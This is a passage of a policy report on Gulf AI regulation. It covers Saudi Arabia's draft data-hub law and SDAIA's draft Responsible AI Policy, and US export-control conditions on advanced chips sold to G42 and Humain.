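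Most early reactions were favorable. Clyde & Co called the model "revolutionary", and Martin Hayward of Pinsent Masons expected it to attract high-quality investment. These firms advise the kind of investors CST hopes to win, so their enthusiasm is better evidence of commercial demand than of safety. CMS warned of tension between a company's home law and Saudi national interests.

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records no step after the consultation closed in May 2025. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected the law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips, but Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of them to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund while the law was still only a proposal.

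### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA's draft policy comes much closer to regulating AI. Riyadh Daily published the call for comments in *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*, and SDAIA collected responses on Istitlaa, the government's consultation platform, from 3 April to 3 May 2026. The draft covers public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors.

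*Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) gives the fullest summary of SDAIA's powers. SDAIA would sort AI systems into four risk tiers (critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible) and publish a register of the results. Nobody could release a critical-risk system, and a developer could release a high-risk system only after SDAIA had accredited its safety reports and test results.

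If SDAIA rated an AI tool for reading chest scans as high risk, the company selling it to hospitals would register with SDAIA and renew its certificate every year. Digital Policy Alert explains that the company would also set up an AI office that reports to SDAIA, name an evaluator to review the tool periodically, and appoint at least one "protection representative" to monitor it. The company would then submit its test results and wait for approval. After release, it would monitor the tool continuously and send SDAIA regular reports on performance, incidents and repairs. If the tool began to miss tumours, SDAIA could order the company to suspend it. Unlike SDAIA's ethics principles, the draft specifies who would check the results and gives that body the power to block a release.

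Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) adds that high-risk systems would need audits, and that SDAIA would award ethics labels based on how well developed a company's compliance was. Companies could also test and certify systems in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting supervised by the regulator. Access Partnership says certain applications would have to be registered, while Digital Policy Alert says companies would have to register, so it is unclear whether a bank with 40 models would register once or 40 times.

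Developers would also have to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-made content. Watermarks work fairly well in images and audio, but paraphrasing can remove them from text, and a credit score or one-line diagnosis has hardly any room for one. SDAIA would probably have to narrow this duty before it could enforce it.

### Whether the policy would bind anyone

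SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy. At the start of December 2026, Digital Policy Alert still listed the close of the consultation as the latest step. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) lists the consultation as running from April to June, so SDAIA may have accepted comments for longer than it first planned.

OECD.AI's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), a database entry from September, classifies the policy as a binding regulation but gives its status as "proposed or under development". It also describes early results, such as greater awareness of AI governance, which probably come from preparatory work with public bodies and companies, since nobody can yet comply with a policy that SDAIA hasn't adopted. According to the entry, supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable later, which suggests the policy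 alone would not be enough.

An SDAIA policy has limited legal force of its own. CMS treats the authority's AI frameworks as non-binding unless another enforceable law supports them. The kingdom's 1992 Basic Law also allows punishment only under Islamic law or a statutory text. SDAIA could use the data protection law against a company that misused patients' records, and the health regulator could make the policy's tests a condition of its approvals. To act against an unlicensed company that used no personal data, SDAIA would need to ask for a new decree or rely on the royal order that created it, which some lawyers read as granting a general power to regulate AI.

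The draft's penalties are also vague. Digital Policy Alert mentions suspension orders and "deterrent measures" against providers that don't comply, but no fines. A company could lose far more from a suspension than from a fine, so these powers could matter a lot if they had a firm legal basis. Without one, a company could challenge the first order on the grounds that SDAIA had no authority to issue it.

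### Who wants a law and who expects one

The UAE's Federal National Council made recommendations supporting AI legislation in December 2024. The recommendations did not bind the Cabinet, and eighteen months later the government set up its new AI authority without having passed an AI statute.

Consultants and commercial lawyers have mostly predicted binding rules without calling for them. DGA Group thinks binding rules will probably follow Saudi Arabia's voluntary frameworks in time, and it advises companies to prepare. Access Partnership expects governance to become more structured but says there is no AI-specific law yet. Both firms sell advice on regulation, so they have a commercial reason to predict more of it. Even if their forecasts are right, they don't show that a law would do any good.

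SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, has come close to making that argument. In September 2026 he warned that fast innovation could increase risks if AI systems made important decisions without enough oversight, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. He wanted governance to keep up with innovation without slowing it down, but he did not say whether that required a statute.

### Legal certainty

A statute could make clear which rules companies must follow. SDAIA has three inconsistent four-level risk scales in circulation. The ethics principles and the draft policy prohibit anything in the top tier, but the risk management framework lets a manager decide how to handle a "catastrophic" score. A hospital supplier could reasonably rate the same tool "high risk" under one document and "medium" under another. A single legal definition would save the supplier work and make it harder for a careless competitor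 to choose the most convenient scale.

Legislators might write the wrong definition into the statute. OECD.AI lists inconsistent definitions and methods among the challenges facing the Saudi policy. Europe had a similar problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems mainly by their intended use and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add those rules in the 2023 negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models popular. Leaving the definitions to regulations, which are easier to revise than a statute, would reduce this risk.

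The cost of compliance is harder to avoid. An AI office, an evaluator, annual registration and regular safety reports would be a small expense for a national bank but a serious one for a ten-person start-up. DGA Group warns government bodies against adding bureaucratic burdens for technology companies. SDAIA's plan to start with large companies and high-risk sectors addresses much of this objection, but a small developer outside those sectors could release a dangerous system before the duties applied to it.

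### Remedies for injured people

The worker injured by the faulty pressure system can already sue, but must show what went wrong inside software that someone else controls. Under the draft policy, the companies would have to document the system's life cycle and record incidents. Those records could be very useful in court, but the companies would report to SDAIA, and the worker would still need a legal right to see the evidence. A statute, unlike a voluntary framework, could grant that right or require the company to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

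Sector regulators can provide some of the same protection more quickly. CMS lists the Saudi central bank, the food and drug authority and the civil aviation authority among the bodies whose rules increasingly apply to AI. These regulators know their industries and can already withhold licences. Qatar, which is also debating a general AI law, has used this approach in finance. In September 2024 its central bank issued an AI guideline that requires licensed firms to get approval before launching a high-risk system.

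A general statute may add little for banks, hospitals and airlines if their sector regulators do their jobs. It would add more for a landlord who screens tenants by algorithm or a factory that buys control software, because they may not have a regulator that checks AI. Sector rules also tend to control whether a product may be sold, and they don't necessarily make it easier for an injured person to win compensation.

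### Duties on frontier developers

The case for a statute is strongest for frontier AI, because data protection law requires no safety tests and no single sector regulator is responsible for a model that works in every sector. If SDAIA classed such a model as high risk, the draft policy would require safety tests before release, a new requirement in the kingdom. But a rule tied to release would come too late to prevent harm the model caused while its developer was still testing it or using it internally.

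The two Saudi drafts could also conflict. Suppose an American company trained and ran a powerful model in an extended hub in Saudi Arabia and offered it only to customers abroad. Under the hub law, American law would govern the company's services in the hub, so SDAIA might have no power to inspect the model. Al Tamimi & Company notes that operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless exempt, so the American company would probably need SDAIA's approval to sell the model to Saudi users. The kingdom could cover models offered only abroad by requiring safety testing in its bilateral agreements.

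Another objection is that most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and a company that disliked a Gulf testing rule could withhold its newest model. The governments have more bargaining power over companies that want to use their electricity and data centres than over those that only want to sell to their consumers. A testing duty attached to large data centres would therefore be harder to avoid than one attached to sales.

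### Trust among foreign partners

Supporters of a statute argue that foreign companies and governments will trust Gulf AI more if courts can enforce the rules. Saudi Arabia seems to accept part of this argument. When it wanted foreigners to store sensitive data in the kingdom, it drafted a law and offered bilateral agreements rather than publishing another set of principles. But it offered to apply their own laws, which is evidence that partners value enforceable commitments, not that they are waiting for a Saudi AI act. The Nvidia sale suggests that at least some of them will do business without either.

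### Regulators that also promote AI

Statutory duties might not restrain the companies that matter most. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman became its chairman when it launched in May 2025. He has also chaired SDAIA's board. The chairman of the UAE's AI company G42 is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. An official who wanted to suspend either company's newest model would have to oppose some of the most powerful people in the country.

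SDAIA both promotes and regulates AI, which makes this harder. In 2026 it also consulted on an "AI-First" policy that, according to DGA Group, would make AI the default consideration in public services. SDAIA may therefore hesitate to block a system that a ministry wants to use.

A regulator with a mixed mandate can still enforce the law. SDAIA has punished dozens of breaches of the data protection law, and the DIFC, which competes for companies, has fined hundreds of them for basic failures. Neither record shows how a regulator would treat a state-backed AI company that broke the law. A statute that in practice bound only private and foreign firms would also give the state's companies an advantage over them.

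A government that wanted the law to apply to its own companies could give testing and enforcement to a body with no role in promoting AI. In Saudi Arabia, the National Cybersecurity Authority could take this role for frontier models, since it already sets and enforces security controls. It would still answer to the same leadership, but its officials would not have to halt a system their own colleagues had built. The law could also require the regulator to publish and explain its decisions, including any exemptions for companies, so that customers and foreign partners could see whether Humain had passed the same tests as other companies.

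## American conditions on advanced chips

The United States already has some power over Humain and G42 because both depend on American-designed chips, whose export it controls. A company that breaks the export rules can lose its supply, so the rules are much harder to ignore than the Gulf states' voluntary ethics principles, but Washington wrote them to protect American security.

### How a licence binds a foreign buyer

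The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced chips. The seller usually applies for a licence. If a server maker wants to ship Nvidia chips to Humain in Riyadh, it tells BIS who will receive them, who will use them and for what. BIS can refuse the sale, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips, a security standard or regular reports. The seller must pass the relevant conditions on to the buyer in writing.

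American rules apply to an advanced chip wherever it goes. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but the rules cover them because the chips rely on American technology. Humain may need American permission to send Nvidia chips to another country or hand them to another Saudi company.

BIS monitors compliance and has an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. The American Bazaar valued an approval for 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine for a first ordinary violation of the Saudi data protection law is about $1.3 million. The 2018 act also allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals who wilfully break the export rules. Collecting a fine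 from a company in Riyadh might be difficult, but BIS can also stop American suppliers from dealing with it.

### From the 2025 agreements to licence-free chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have capped the UAE's chip imports and restricted exports of some powerful models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May and negotiated directly with the Gulf states.

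The UAE reached an agreement the same month. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provides for a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that meets "robust US security standards" and is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The published text does not specify a number of chips. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites American press reports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030.

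Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations would follow extensive physical security and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments.

Saudi Arabia followed in November. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had already given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a memorandum that gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The two governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) on their AI partnership covers chip supply, infrastructure, skills and investment,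 but does not mention safety tests or people's rights.

That same week Washington approved the first large sales to both state-backed companies. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's share was about 7 percent of the UAE's reported annual quota.

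The department did not publish those requirements. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people who discussed the approvals would not describe the specific security conditions. American law also keeps licensing information confidential unless the government decides releasing it is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore don't know what the companies must report, which breaches would stop deliveries, or whether G42 and Humain accepted the same terms.

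On 10 July 2026 BIS loosened the rules for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia. Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and so can eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries in the country. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but only until 6 April 2027. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless BIS adds them to the approved list. BIS plans to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that, like G42, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon.

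Chips exported without a licence carry no licence conditions. The terms of the November 2025 approval presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under it. For newer purchases, Washington has to rely on G42's undertakings, general rules about how buyers use chips, and the threat of letting the company's status lapse. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce Department official who said there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about such sales.

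Humain is still expanding under the stricter system. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer.

### What the known conditions protect

The published conditions and undertakings fall mostly into three groups:

| Purpose | Known conditions and undertakings |
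|---|---|
| Preventing diversion to China | Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and G42 removed the Huawei equipment it had. G42 also agreed to let American officials monitor its chips. |
| Physical and cyber security | Approved Emirati organisations must follow security protocols and accept audits and outside validation. |
| Customer screening | Chip sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is. So do sales to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to such companies. |
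| Safety of models or their effects on people | None published. |

G42's monitoring system goes beyond ordinary audits. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he said it would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes a proposal for continuous cryptographic tracking of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

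A Chinese company could also avoid the limits on buying chips by renting them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule as a way to prevent this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

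The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule should also apply to sales to G42, because the company's approved status does not override controls on how buyers use chips.

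No published condition requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, check it for bias or compensate people it harms. The 2025 US-UAE framework mentions efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" but does not define them. G42's security system draws on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls that also covers privacy, but this does not entitle people whose data G42 holds to complain to BIS. Unpublished terms could go further, but neither government has said they do.

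Some export rules do concern catastrophic harm. For example, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips if it knows the buyer plans to use them for work on chemical or biological weapons. But suppose an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi that could help a stranger design a dangerous virus. If the company kept its chips secure and served no prohibited customers, it could release the model without testing it and still meet every published condition.

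### Whether chip security is enough

Emirati officials and G42 say the existing safeguards are strong. Al Otaiba called them a global benchmark for securing American technology. After the July decision, G42 said the UAE had shown that "innovation, security and responsible stewardship can advance together". They have a good case on theft and diversion. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, so strict data centre security also protects people outside the United States. Washington can withhold the next shipment of chips, which is probably a stronger threat than any fine a new Gulf regulator could impose.

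It is hard to judge how well the safeguards work because neither government has published audit results. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could still reach China. She also objected that Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. Helberg denied that the purchase had won the UAE technology it could not otherwise have had. No authority has found improper conduct.

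Like SDAIA, the Commerce Department has mixed aims. It polices chip exports but defended the November 2025 approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, describes the sale as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The department may therefore hesitate to suspend a large customer over a minor breach.

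Even strict enforcement would leave Gulf residents without rights under these rules. Someone in Riyadh who is refused a loan by a model running on Humain's chips can't ask BIS for an explanation, and an injured worker can't use a breached licence condition to claim compensation from BIS. The companies owe these duties to the American government, which can waive them. Within 18 months that government went from planning to cap the UAE's chips to giving G42 licence-free access. In November 2026 it formally removed the control on model weights, which it had never enforced. Gulf governments that relied on these rules for safety would have no vote on later changes to them.

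### American pressure against regulation

Washington might also discourage the Gulf states from passing AI laws. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. The Commerce Department cited the plan when it approved the sales to G42 and Humain.

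Trade talks could turn this general dislike into pressure on a particular law. The White House fact sheet says that the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed to work on reducing non-tariff barriers and recognising standards. Saudi Arabia had already agreed to accept vehicles that meet American federal safety standards as meeting its own. An American AI company could ask for similar treatment and argue that a Saudi test before release is a trade barrier. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reports that officials wanted the UAE to align more closely with American technology and standards while preserving its sovereignty.

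There is little evidence so far that this pressure has stopped either country from passing a binding AI law. No published term of either agreement forbids one. Both countries already relied on soft law before 2025, and their officials have explained that choice without mentioning Washington. SDAIA also proposed mandatory approval of high-risk systems in April 2026, less than five months after the Saudi agreement. American pressure is more likely to affect what a future law requires of American companies than whether the Gulf states pass one.

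### Whether a Gulf law would earn more trust

A domestic law could make Gulf promises more credible, because local inspectors and courts could enforce it even if the US government lost interest. BIS's July rule offers some support for this view. In it, BIS praises the UAE's system for controlling trade in sensitive goods, which rests partly on a 2021 federal decree-law, and lists the country's commitment to effective export controls among its reasons for treating the UAE better. When another Emirati company applies for approved status, BIS will consider that company's compliance record.

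But that is evidence about trade law, and BIS had other reasons too. The rule cites the UAE's role in the American-Israeli campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Military and commercial ties may therefore have mattered more than Emirati law. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain won approval for as many chips as the UAE's G42, although neither country had an AI statute.

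Washington's terms for G42 suggest that it values American ownership more than Emirati regulation. If G42 and Core42 do not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep their status. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. BIS has not offered to extend the deadline if the UAE passes an AI law.
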